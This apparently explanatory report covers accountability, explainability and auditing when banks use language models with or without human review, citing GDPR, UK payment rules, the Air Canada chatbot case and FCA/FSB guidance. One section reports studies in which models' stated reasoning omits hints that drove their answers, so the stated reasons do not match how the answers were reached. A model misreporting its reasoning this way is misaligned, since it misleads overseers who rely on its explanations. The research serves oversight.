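A lender could approve clear loan applications automatically and send every proposed refusal to a loan officer. This puts human review where a mistake would harm applicants most. The refusals fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the officers make the decisions themselves, and under the SCHUFA judgment that means more than following a score. A lender that cannot give its officers enough time would do better to treat its refusals as automated and offer a proper review on request. This costs less and is more honest than having officers sign refusals without reading the files.

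**Internal summary.** A summary of a staff meeting needs no approval under any of these rules. The main risk may come before the summary is written, if an employee pastes confidential client information into an outside tool. This is why MAS gives restrictions on such inputs as an example of a basic policy. More control is needed if staff use a summary to make a decision. For example, when a loan officer relies on a model's summary of an applicant's file that leaves out a second income, the summary becomes part of a credit decision, and the lender has to control it as such.

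## Who answers for a wrong output?

When a firm's AI makes a mistake that costs a customer money, the firm usually has to put it right, whether or not an employee approved the output. The choice between straight-through processing and human approval has more effect on who must explain the mistake, both inside the firm and to its regulator.

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and accept the consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay for the loss. Oversight is watching a system and stepping in when it goes wrong. These often fall to different parties. For example, an analyst oversees the payment desk's model overnight, but the head of payments is accountable for how the desk works, and the bank is liable for the desk's losses.

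### One wrong payment

Suppose the model completes the Hansen Marine instruction with a valid account that belongs to another company, and $18,400 goes there.

| | Under STP | Under human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Reports the error and asks for the money back | The same |
| Reviewer | Not involved | May have to explain the approval to the bank |
| Workflow owner | Explains why the checks released the payment | Also explains the reviewer's workload, screen and training |
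| Senior manager | Answers to the regulator for the desk's controls | The same, including whether human review worked |
| Bank | Pays if law or contract puts the loss on it | The same |
| Model supplier | Answers to the bank under their contract | The same |

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank has made a payment correctly if it used the account details its customer gave, even if those details were wrong, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If the bank itself sends the money to the wrong account, it must generally refund the customer without undue delay. Here the customer left out the details and the bank's model filled them in, so the mistake looks like the bank's. But larger companies can give up this protection by contract.

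An employee's approval does not change this, but the customer's might. If the bank had sent the completed instruction back and the customer had confirmed it, the bank could argue that the customer had supplied the wrong account. For large payments to new accounts, asking the customer to confirm may therefore protect the bank better than asking a reviewer, and the customer is more likely to know the right account.

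### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a firm's responsibility for its chatbot comes from outside finance. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

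In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

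The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI. But the tribunal applied ordinary negligence law, and the same argument would probably fail for a bank too. The argument is even weaker for UK financial firms. In October 2026, the FCA reminded them that they are responsible for the outputs of AI systems they develop, buy or deploy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

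### Senior managers and reasonable steps

In the UK, a senior manager can also be personally accountable under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The regime began in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to prevent it.

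The regulator can't hold a manager responsible for a wrong payment without proving that the manager fell short. The FCA's guidance on its conduct rules stresses "personal culpability", which means that the manager either acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) points out that regulators have not asked firms to appoint a senior manager for AI. The chief operations officer is usually responsible for technology, and the chief risk officer for risk controls. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other managers could use this to escape responsibility for AI in their own areas. The payment desk's senior manager would therefore need to know how the repair model performs, even if another department bought it.

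The regulators' action over TSB, a UK bank, gives some idea of what reasonable steps involve. A failed IT migration in 2018 affected 5.2 million customers. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Abarca had not obtained the necessary assurance that the main supplier was ready. The PRA fined him even though its notice records that he shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager.

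The TSB case did not involve AI, but a manager could make a similar mistake with a language model by accepting the supplier's accuracy figure without testing the model on the bank's own payments.

Responsibility is less clear when a manager tests a model and it still fails. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a senior manager who approves a tool after a successful pilot, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. Waiting times fall from a month to two days and 95% of customers get the same result as before, but the tool fails the other 5% badly. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable but considers the point open. Presumably, a manager who learned of the failures within a week and stopped the tool would have a much better defence than one who had no way of finding out.

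### What the FCA has clarified

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) concluded that regulators were not doing enough about AI. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on AI. It had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, and that fear of personal liability might be slowing adoption.

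The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the committee's description of their approach as "wait and see" (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). The FCA pointed to its 2024 statement on how existing rules, including the senior managers regime, apply to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Mills Review left the regime unchanged in July (Mondaq, *Report Issued By The Mills Review*, 2026).

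On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that senior managers do not have to be technical experts, but they need to understand the AI in their area well enough to challenge it. Good practice also includes owning the risks from the design stage. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it, which left gaps in accountability when problems appeared.

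The examples create no new requirements. They give managers a better idea of what a sensible process looks like, but apparently not of how much testing is enough or what error rate would make approval unreasonable. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that they do little to clarify what the FCA expects. The FCA has a reason to avoid setting a single acceptable error rate, since one rate would make little sense for uses as different as payment repair and complaint letters. Still, the committee asked about the level of assurance, and senior managers may not get a firm answer until regulators decide a case about AI.

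### Can a reviewer end up taking the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it can take the blame. Elish compared the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. Many accounts blamed the operators, but a light on the control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

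The payment desk could easily put a reviewer in this position. Under selective review, a reviewer who is busy all day checks 160 repairs, about 13 of them wrong. At a 70% detection rate, the reviewer approves about four of the wrong ones. Over 250 working days, that adds up to about 960 wrong payments approved by someone performing as the desk expects. If one of them causes a large loss, the log will record who approved it but not whether anyone else would have caught it.

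Elish's argument rests on case studies, so it does not establish how often this happens. Financial regulators often hold more senior people or the firm responsible. They fined both TSB and one of its executives, and the Securities and Exchange Commission issued its Knight Capital order against the firm, not the technician who missed a server. A reviewer is probably more likely to be blamed in an internal disciplinary process, which outsiders rarely see.

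Maker-checker partly depends on the opposite idea, that people check more carefully when they have to put their name to an approval. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. But in a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, imposing accountability made no difference, though pilots who already felt responsible for their performance double-checked the automation more.

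The kind of accountability also matters. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify their decision process to someone whose view they do not know. If reviewers know that their manager wants a short queue, accountability to that manager may make them approve outputs faster.

Each argument can be right for a different kind of desk. A named approver has a reason to check when there is enough time, the original instruction is on the screen and rejecting a payment does not hurt the approver's performance figures. Elish's argument fits a desk where the reviewer has 30 seconds and sees only the model's answer. After a reviewer misses an error, the bank can find out which kind of desk it has by giving the same output to several other reviewers. If most of them approve it too, the workflow is at fault and its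 owner should answer for the error.

### JPMorgan Chase's approach

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB on 22 July 2026, treats oversight and accountability as separate. Accountability means that identifiable people own the system, its approved use, its controls and the material decisions made through it. Oversight means monitoring the system and intervening, which need not always involve a person in real time and could include automated limits, alerts, sampling or review after the event. The payment desk could therefore release repairs by STP and still have a named owner.

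The bank considers human approval important for irreversible or high-impact actions but sees practical limits when agents take many steps or work with other agents. It therefore wants firms to add controls that stop an unauthorised action before it takes effect. According to Mondaq's account of the October examples, the FCA similarly says that firms should not rely too heavily on a person stepping in, and should consider whether the model or its deployment needs fixing instead.

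JPMorgan Chase also recommends records that show who authorised an action, within what limits, and how that authority passed from one person or agent to another. For the Hansen payment, such a record might show that a manager raised the limit for automatic release from $10,000 to $50,000 in March. An approval log with only the reviewer's name would omit the manager's decision, which was more important.

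The bank suggests looking for rubber-stamping and other ineffective oversight in patterns of approvals, changes, escalations and overrides. These patterns, like a low override rate, are reason to investigate but do not prove carelessness.

The letter describes controls the bank is still building, and a large bank has an interest in flexible rules. It focuses on governance and does not discuss compensation for customers. In 2022 BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, criticised a proposed EU directive on AI liability because consumers seeking compensation would still have had to prove a company's fault, which it thought practically impossible with opaque systems. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

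These positions are compatible, but a bank could adopt everything JPMorgan Chase recommends and still leave a customer unable to prove a claim. The records of delegated authority could be the evidence the customer needs, but the bank would hold them, and the letter does not propose sharing them. UK consumers seem to care about this. In research for the Mills Review, 67% worried about lacking protection if something went wrong with AI in financial services.

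### What a bank can recover from its supplier

A bank that compensates a customer may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the model. Software contracts commonly limit a supplier's total liability, often to the fees the buyer paid over the previous year. If the payment desk pays $300 a day for model use, a year of 250 working days costs $75,000. Under STP, wrong repairs cost the desk $30,000 a day, so a $75,000 limit would cover two and a half days of losses.

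The bank might not recover even that much, because a 2% error rate may not breach the contract if the supplier never promised a particular accuracy. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, would not help the bank. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses.

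Contract terms that help the bank prevent errors may therefore be worth more than a promise of compensation. The FCA suggests that firms consider negotiating a right to notice of model changes. A week's notice would let the payment desk run the new version on old repairs before using it on live ones. The FCA also found that some firms had relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them, and that one firm had to redesign a product when its supplier retired the underlying model.

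A single bank may have little power to change a large AI company's standard terms. JPMorgan Chase wants policymakers to set minimum expectations for suppliers' controls and the information they give customers. In the UK, the Treasury can designate important technology companies as critical third parties, which lets regulators oversee their services to financial firms directly. In April 2026, the Treasury expected to make its first designation decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Designation would not relieve a bank of responsibility for the systems it uses.

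### When the customer's own agent pays

Responsibility is harder to settle when the customer uses an AI agent too. Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay a builder's invoices of up to £5,000. A forged invoice arrives with a new account number, and the agent sends £4,000 to the forger. The bank received an authenticated instruction within the customer's limit, but the customer never agreed to pay that account.

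UK banks must generally refund payments that the customer did not authorise, although a customer who was grossly negligent with security details can lose this protection. The dispute would therefore depend on whether permission to pay the builder's invoices counts as consent to this payment. If the agent had instead sent £8,000, exceeding its limit, the customer would have a stronger argument, but the bank might reply that it could not have known about the limit.

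Fraud rules do not clearly settle the matter either. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many consumers tricked into making bank transfers, but the rules describe a fraudster who deceives a consumer, so it is unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts. In the United States, Regulation E generally does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave account access to the "person" who made it. The regulation defines a person as an individual or an organisation, so it is unclear how the rule applies to an AI agent.

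These disputes could become common. About a fifth of UK adults, or 11 million people, are likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set, according to FCA research reported by Retail Banker International. Many may expect more protection than they have, since only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse after acting on advice from general-purpose AI tools, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

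The FCA plans to work with the industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework covering AI agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. JPMorgan Chase wants common standards that let one system establish who is acting, within what limits and with whose permission. If the customer's instructions reached the bank in a form its software could check, the bank could reject the £8,000 payment before it left. The forged £4,000 invoice would still pass a check on the amount, so the instructions would also have to include the builder's account number.

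## Which design is easier to explain and to audit?

A payment desk that uses straight-through processing is usually easier to audit than one with human review, because software carries out every step and can record it. With human review, a customer or auditor can question the reviewer. No design explains why a language model produced a particular output, which becomes a problem when a customer has a legal right to an explanation.

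### Four meanings of transparency

People use "transparency" for at least four different things, and a bank can provide one without the others. For the Hansen Marine payment, they would be:

- **Disclosure:** the bank tells the customer that it uses AI to repair instructions.
- **Record:** the bank can show what came in, what the model returned, which checks ran and what went out.
- **Explanation:** someone can say why the model chose this account and not another.
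- **Justification:** someone can give a good reason for the payment, such as that the customer's last twelve payments to Hansen went to the same account.

A decision can have a sound justification even if the explanation is that the model made it for a poor reason. For example, the model might have picked the right account only because it came first in a list, but the payment history would still support the choice.

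The June 2026 draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand how a system turns inputs into outputs, and transparency as the extent to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people who need it. A bank could therefore publish everything it knows about a model without being able to explain any of its outputs.

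| | STP | Full review | Selective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Should not imply that a person checks | Should not overstate how carefully a person checks | Should make clear that many items go out unseen |
| Record | Can be complete | Has gaps where the reviewer works outside the system | Must also show why each item waited or went out |
| Explanation | Limited by the model | Limited by the model | Limited by the model |
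| Justification | Comes from rules and checks set in advance | Comes from the reviewer | Comes from the reviewer for held items and from rules for the rest |

In its draft, the FSB suggests that firms tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, when AI might materially influence a decision about them, and what rights they have to an explanation or a review. It does not expect firms to disclose their use of AI in every case.

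### What a complete log leaves out

The desk's software already logs each instruction, output and check, and it can also save the prompt and the documents the model retrieved. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) built such a log for financial tasks. Their log also records which version of the document collection the model searched and which passages it used, so an auditor can see what a source contained when the model used it, even if someone has since updated it.

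None of this explains the output. The model performs billions of arithmetic operations to turn the instruction into a bank code, and even if the bank saved every intermediate number, no one could tell from them why the model produced that code.

An auditor can use the log to run an experiment, removing the word "Bergen" from the instruction and running the model again several times. If the bank code changes, the word influenced it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests models' explanations in a similar way, comparing the inputs an explanation implies were influential with those that changed the answer. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 explained its choices between job candidates by their age, skills and traits but never mentioned gender.

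Such experiments need the original model. If the supplier has retired that version, the auditor can only test its replacement, which may respond differently.

### Whether stated reasoning can be trusted

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a bank can store that text too. The text sometimes provides the missing explanation, but it can also read like an explanation without being one.

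Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so detail is not a sign that a rationale is faithful.

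*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models and averaged 54% when the hint was an answer the user seemed to favour. A credit file can contain a similar hint, such as a relationship manager's note that the borrower is "a strong client". A model might write a more favourable memo because of that note without citing it.

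Young also found that about 87.5% of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as suppression, but the answers may also be short and leave out most of the thinking. Either way, a bank that stores only the final answer loses the more informative text, and some suppliers show customers only a summary of the thinking.

These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. The percentages also come from exam questions with planted hints, and the models tested are no longer the newest.

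*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's explanations of its own answers do, on average, help predict how it will behave in other cases, although some explanations misled every model that used them to make predictions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. If that holds for financial work, the reasoning may be least informative on the easy, routine items that a bank most wants to automate.

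Stored reasoning is therefore useful for giving investigators leads, such as a mention of an account that appears nowhere in the customer's records. But the stored text is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did, and a bank should not present it to a customer as the reason for a decision.

### Whether the same input gives the same output

Auditors often check a calculation by repeating it. This can fail with a language model even when engineers turn off deliberate randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains that computers can get slightly different results from the same sum if they do the operations in a different order, and a small difference early in a text can change everything after it.

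Identical requests can get different answers partly because a supplier's server processes them in batches with other customers' requests, and the size of the batch can change the order of operations. Khatchadourian and Franco describe a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. The company also showed that engineers can remove this source of variation by rewriting the calculations.

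Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about US banks' annual filings, drafting client messages in a fixed format and writing database queries. They ran each condition 16 times. At temperature zero, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B, gave identical outputs every time. On questions about the filings, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent 75% of the time and Mistral Medium 56%. GPT-OSS-120B was consistent 12.5% of the time, or in two of 16 runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%.

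The researchers overstate their results when they conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better and label the largest one "non-compliant". Five models are too few to show that size is the cause, and the researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite. Their main test also counted any difference in wording as a failure, but the supervisory texts they cite call for consistent and traceable decisions, and two differently worded summaries can support the same decision.

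Stability also depended on the type of task. With a little randomness added, database queries stayed stable, but only 25% to 75% of answers about the filings did. A bank code is short and structured, like a query, so payment repairs may be more repeatable than credit memos.

A repeatable model can still be wrong in the same way every time. Firms should save the original output for audits, because running the model again may not recreate it.

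### What a reviewer adds to the record

A human reviewer can justify a decision and answer questions about that justification. If Hansen Marine complains, a named employee can say that the account matched the last invoice, and an investigator can ask whether the employee checked the invoice's date. A model can also generate answers to follow-up questions, but it produces them after the event, and they have no reliable connection to the original calculation.

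People can also misreport the reasons for their decisions. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and explain why. In some rounds the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and in the rest they often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A reviewer explaining an approval six months later may similarly describe the checks they normally do instead of the ones they did. A reason written at the time, with a link to the document the reviewer relied on, is better evidence.

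Reviewers also make changes that the log doesn't record. Suppose a reviewer approves the model's repair, notices a mistake a minute later and corrects the account number directly in the payment system. The account number in the review log no longer matches the one on the payment. Software can catch this by comparing each approved record with the payment sent, but it cannot capture a phone call that the reviewer never wrote down.

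Different reviewers may also decide the same case differently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe in *Noise* (2021) an insurance company where underwriters priced the same cases independently. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55%, when executives had expected about 10%. If loan officers vary as much, some applicants' results depend on which officer reviewed the application, and each officer can still write a reasonable justification. A bank can measure this variation by occasionally giving two reviewers the same case without telling them it is a test.

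### The FSB's practice and its circular remedy

Under the FSB's explainability practice, firms should understand how explainable their different systems are and, where appropriate and feasible, choose more explainable AI or consider compensating controls. InfoCom describes the same choice in the final October version, along with transparency suited to each audience. PYMNTS reports that the FSB also warns in that version that less explainable models can undermine transparency.

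How much explainability a firm needs depends on the use. The June draft accepts less explainability for some fraud detection, where a complex model may predict much better, and suggests more for credit and insurance decisions. Some methods analyse a model after it has produced an output, for example by estimating how much each input contributed. The draft advises firms to combine several of these methods, because each rests on assumptions and some use models of their own.

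The draft's compensating controls are:

- stricter limits on what the firm may use the system for
- comparison with a benchmark or a rival model
- tests with changed or extreme inputs
- stronger data governance
- more extensive validation and testing
- more human oversight, such as closer scrutiny of outputs

Adding a human reviewer because nobody can explain the model's output can be circular, since the reviewer can't explain it either. The less explainable a system is, the more the firm depends on reviewers who have little basis for judging its output.

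In one of the draft's examples, a large insurer uses a language model to help staff process claims. The supplier admits that it does not fully understand how the model reaches its outputs. The insurer has the model set out its steps, but knows from research that these may not be the steps the model used. The insurer therefore requires qualified staff to check every output before use, and sends none directly to customers.

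Whether human review works depends on staff being able to check the output without understanding the model. A claims handler can compare a summary with the customer's documents, and a payment reviewer can compare an account number with past payments. In those cases the model's reasoning hardly matters. But if the model rates a claim as "probably fraudulent" and gives no evidence the handler can verify, the handler has to either investigate from scratch or trust the rating. Showing the model's explanation may not help, since in the FCA's experiment explanations often made reviewers worse at catching errors.

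The other controls avoid this circularity because they don't require anyone to understand each output. The insurer also limited the system to some of its claims handlers and planned tests of how stable the outputs were. In another example, a retail lender with a hard-to-explain credit model runs it alongside its older non-AI model and compares the results. Its compliance experts also removed inputs correlated with characteristics the lender isn't allowed to use. If such controls can't bring the risk within the firm's limits, under the draft the firm should consider a more explainable system, even if it performs worse.

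### A refused loan

For a payment, a good record and a sound justification are usually enough. A refused loan is harder to explain, because US and EU law both require the lender to give some account of how it reached the decision.

**United States.** Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It is not specific enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or scored too low on the lender's own credit scoring system.

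The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered. This affects each design differently:

| How the lender refused | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| A scoring system refused automatically | Factors the system actually scored |
| A loan officer refused by judgment | Factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed |
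| The score was borderline and an officer then refused | Both |

Selective review therefore needs the most careful records. For a borderline case, the lender has to know which factors determined the score and what the officer looked at.

A language model could write the notice, but it may change the reasons. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gave language models a predictive model's output, along with how much each input had raised or lowered it, and asked for an explanation in plain words. The language models nearly always stated the predicted probability correctly, but they sometimes got the direction of an input's effect wrong. In 86% of those cases, they presented something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the adverse decision. In a set of German loan data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, although it sounds like a weakness.

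Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 3% of favourable inputs this way, while the worst figures were 51% to 59%. More expensive models were generally more faithful. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that a fluent but unfounded credit rationale is more persuasive than the correct one, so the remaining errors still matter.

Giving the model no list of factors is worse. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that when language models had to work out which inputs mattered to a credit model, their rankings generally matched the real ones poorly. In a safer design, ordinary code selects the reasons from the score, the language model only rewords them, and a final check confirms that the notice contains exactly those reasons.

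The lender loses that option if a language model reads the whole application and makes the decision itself. The model produces no scored factors, only its stated reasoning, and the lender would struggle to show that the reasons it gave were the actual ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, said in 2022 that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons is in the regulation itself.

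In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

The court held that the customer had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

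The right applies to automated decisions under Article 22, so after the SCHUFA judgment a lender may owe this explanation even if an employee signed the refusal.

With a conventional scorecard, a lender can easily calculate what would have changed the result. For example, it can raise the applicant's monthly income from €2,600 to €2,900 in the formula and see whether the application passes. With a language model, the lender would have to run both versions many times. If the model refused all 20 runs at €2,600 and approved 14 of 20 at €2,900, the lender could honestly say only that a higher income would probably have helped. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines how easily such advice can be wrong even when the stated reason is correct.

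US law entitles a refused applicant to the principal reasons for the decision, while EU law lets the applicant ask how the lender used their data to reach it. A lender can meet both requirements by using a scorecard to decide and a language model only to write the letter. If a loan officer instead signs off on a language model's recommendation, the lender may meet neither requirement unless the officer has read the file and can give their own reasons.

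### An audit record for one payment

The following record is for a version of the Hansen payment in which the model chose the wrong account and a reviewer corrected it. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Full original text, received 09:14:02 by secure file |
| Model | Supplier, exact version, temperature and version of the desk's prompt |
| Sources retrieved | Customer's payee list and last 12 payments to Hansen, as they stood at 09:14 |
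| Model output | Bank code, account ending 4417, $18,400, confidence score 0.97 |
| Model's stated reasoning | Saved in full and marked "generated text, unverified" |
| Checks | Account format: pass. Past payments: fail, all 12 went to account ending 2093. Confidence above 0.95: pass. Amount below $50,000: pass |
| Route | Held for review by the past-payments rule, version 8 |
| Reviewer | Employee ID, opened 09:16:10, closed 09:19:50 |
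| Shown to reviewer | Instruction, proposed repair and past payments, but not the model's reasoning |
| Change | Account ending 4417 replaced with account ending 2093 |
| Reviewer's reason | "Customer's finance office confirmed no change of account", with a link to the call record |
| Action | Payment reference, sent 09:19:52 to account ending 2093 |
| Authority | Name of the manager who approved the current rules and limits, with the date |
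| Later events | Complaints, recalls or corrections, added as they happen |

Under STP, the four fields about the reviewer and the change would be empty, and the other fields would be the same. The record would still be complete, but the only justification for the payment would be that it had passed the checks. An auditor may therefore need the version number of each rule to determine which checks were in force that morning.

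Under human review, the most useful field in the audit log may be the one that records what was on the reviewer's screen. Without it, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who approved the account ending 4417 ignored the past payments or never saw them.

Storage is cheap. If each record took up 50 kilobytes, the desk's 10,000 repairs would need 500 megabytes a day, or about 125 gigabytes over 250 working days. It is harder to protect the customer data in the log and to get reviewers to write useful reasons. Devin, who responded to the FSB's draft as an individual, proposed requiring evidence for each decision only where a firm materially relies on AI, for example in credit or claims handling, and not for routine administrative help. That limit seems sensible, since a reviewer who had to justify every minor correction would soon stop writing real reasons for anything.

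## How can a firm tell whether it can reduce human review?

Before a firm reduces human review, it needs to know how often the outputs it plans to release without review are wrong. It can estimate this by carefully checking a random sample. A sample provides little information about rare, very expensive mistakes, so the firm also needs limits on what the system can do and a way to bring reviewers back.

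### From a silent trial to release

The table shows how the payment desk might reduce review in stages. The thresholds are invented.

| Stage | What happens to the model's repair | Evidence needed to advance | What sends the desk back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nothing, because staff still repair the payment themselves | Over a full month, the model is at least as accurate as staff on every common type of instruction | A serious error that nobody can explain keeps the model in the trial |
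| Approval of every item | It takes effect once a person approves it | Fewer than 1% of the repairs that the filter would have released are wrong | A new type of serious error, or reviewers who miss most planted errors |
| Selective review | It waits only if the filter flags it | Fewer than 1.9% of flagged repairs are wrong, so reviewing them no longer pays | More than 1% of released repairs are wrong, or one fault affects many payments |
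| STP with sampled checks | It takes effect, and staff check a random sample afterwards | – | Any of the above, a very large loss or a new model version |

In the silent trial, software compares the model's repairs with those of staff. When they differ, someone has to find out which was right. If staff get 3% of repairs wrong and the model gets 2% wrong, counting every difference as the model's mistake would put the model's error rate at nearly 5%. The trial can't show whether reviewers will catch the model's errors once its answers are on their screens.

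The FSB's June draft describes a large bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business against the non-AI model it already used. The new model did not consistently perform better, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed deployment and kept the old model. The new model was not generative AI, but comparison with the existing process is also the right test for a payment desk.

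The draft also says firms should preferably set performance thresholds before they see the outputs. A team that has spent a year on a model can easily persuade itself that a result of 1.2% is close enough to a 1% threshold.

While people still approve everything, the desk can test its filter before relying on it by recording which repairs the filter would have released. Reviewers would find about 28 errors a day among those 8,000 repairs, or 0.35%. Because reviewers catch 70% of errors, the true error rate is 0.35% divided by 0.7, or 0.5%.

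Payments executives describe a similar sequence in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*. They say employees assess how software performs before widening its permissions, and transactions outside its limits return to staff. Their companies sell payment services and software, so they have an interest in making automation sound well controlled.

A desk needs enough reviewers to go back a stage. If it has kept only the 15 it needs for selective review, they can check 2,400 of the day's 10,000 repairs. The desk has to decide in advance whether the other 7,600 will wait, return to their senders or go through an older system.

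### How many items to check

If the desk checks 600 random repairs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, because a rate of 0.5% or higher would produce an error-free sample of that size at most 5% of the time. More generally, if a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate when the sample contains no errors.

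This assumes that the people checking the sample notice every error. If they detect only 70%, a true error rate of 0.5% looks like 0.35%, and the desk needs about 860 clean items. If the errors that pass the filter are mostly hard to spot and reviewers detect only 30%, the desk needs 2,000. Checking 860 repairs takes 43 staff hours and costs $1,720, much less than one day of full review.

A sample may contain a few errors and still be good enough, as long as it is larger. These are the approximate sample sizes needed to show an error rate below 0.5%:

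| Errors found | If checkers detect every error | If checkers detect 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 860 |
| 1 | 950 | 1,360 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 2,220 |

A test that allows no errors can fail a good system. If the checkers make no mistakes, a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 600 items without an error, but a 93% chance of passing a test that allows up to three errors in 1,550 items. The desk must choose the test beforehand, because a team that adds more items whenever it finds an error will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

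The items also have to be randomly selected from many customers and days, because the first 600 repairs on a Monday may come from a few companies. If errors clustered by customer as much as they clustered by receipt in Gurram's work, the desk would need about 1,200 clean items instead of 600.

Checking only flagged items can be misleading. Suppose the filter deteriorates and flags 100 of the day's 200 errors instead of 160. The error rate in the flagged pile falls from 8% to 5%, so the model seems to have improved, but the number of errors among released repairs has risen from 40 to 100. The desk can discover this only by sampling the released pile.

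### Rare large losses need their own checks

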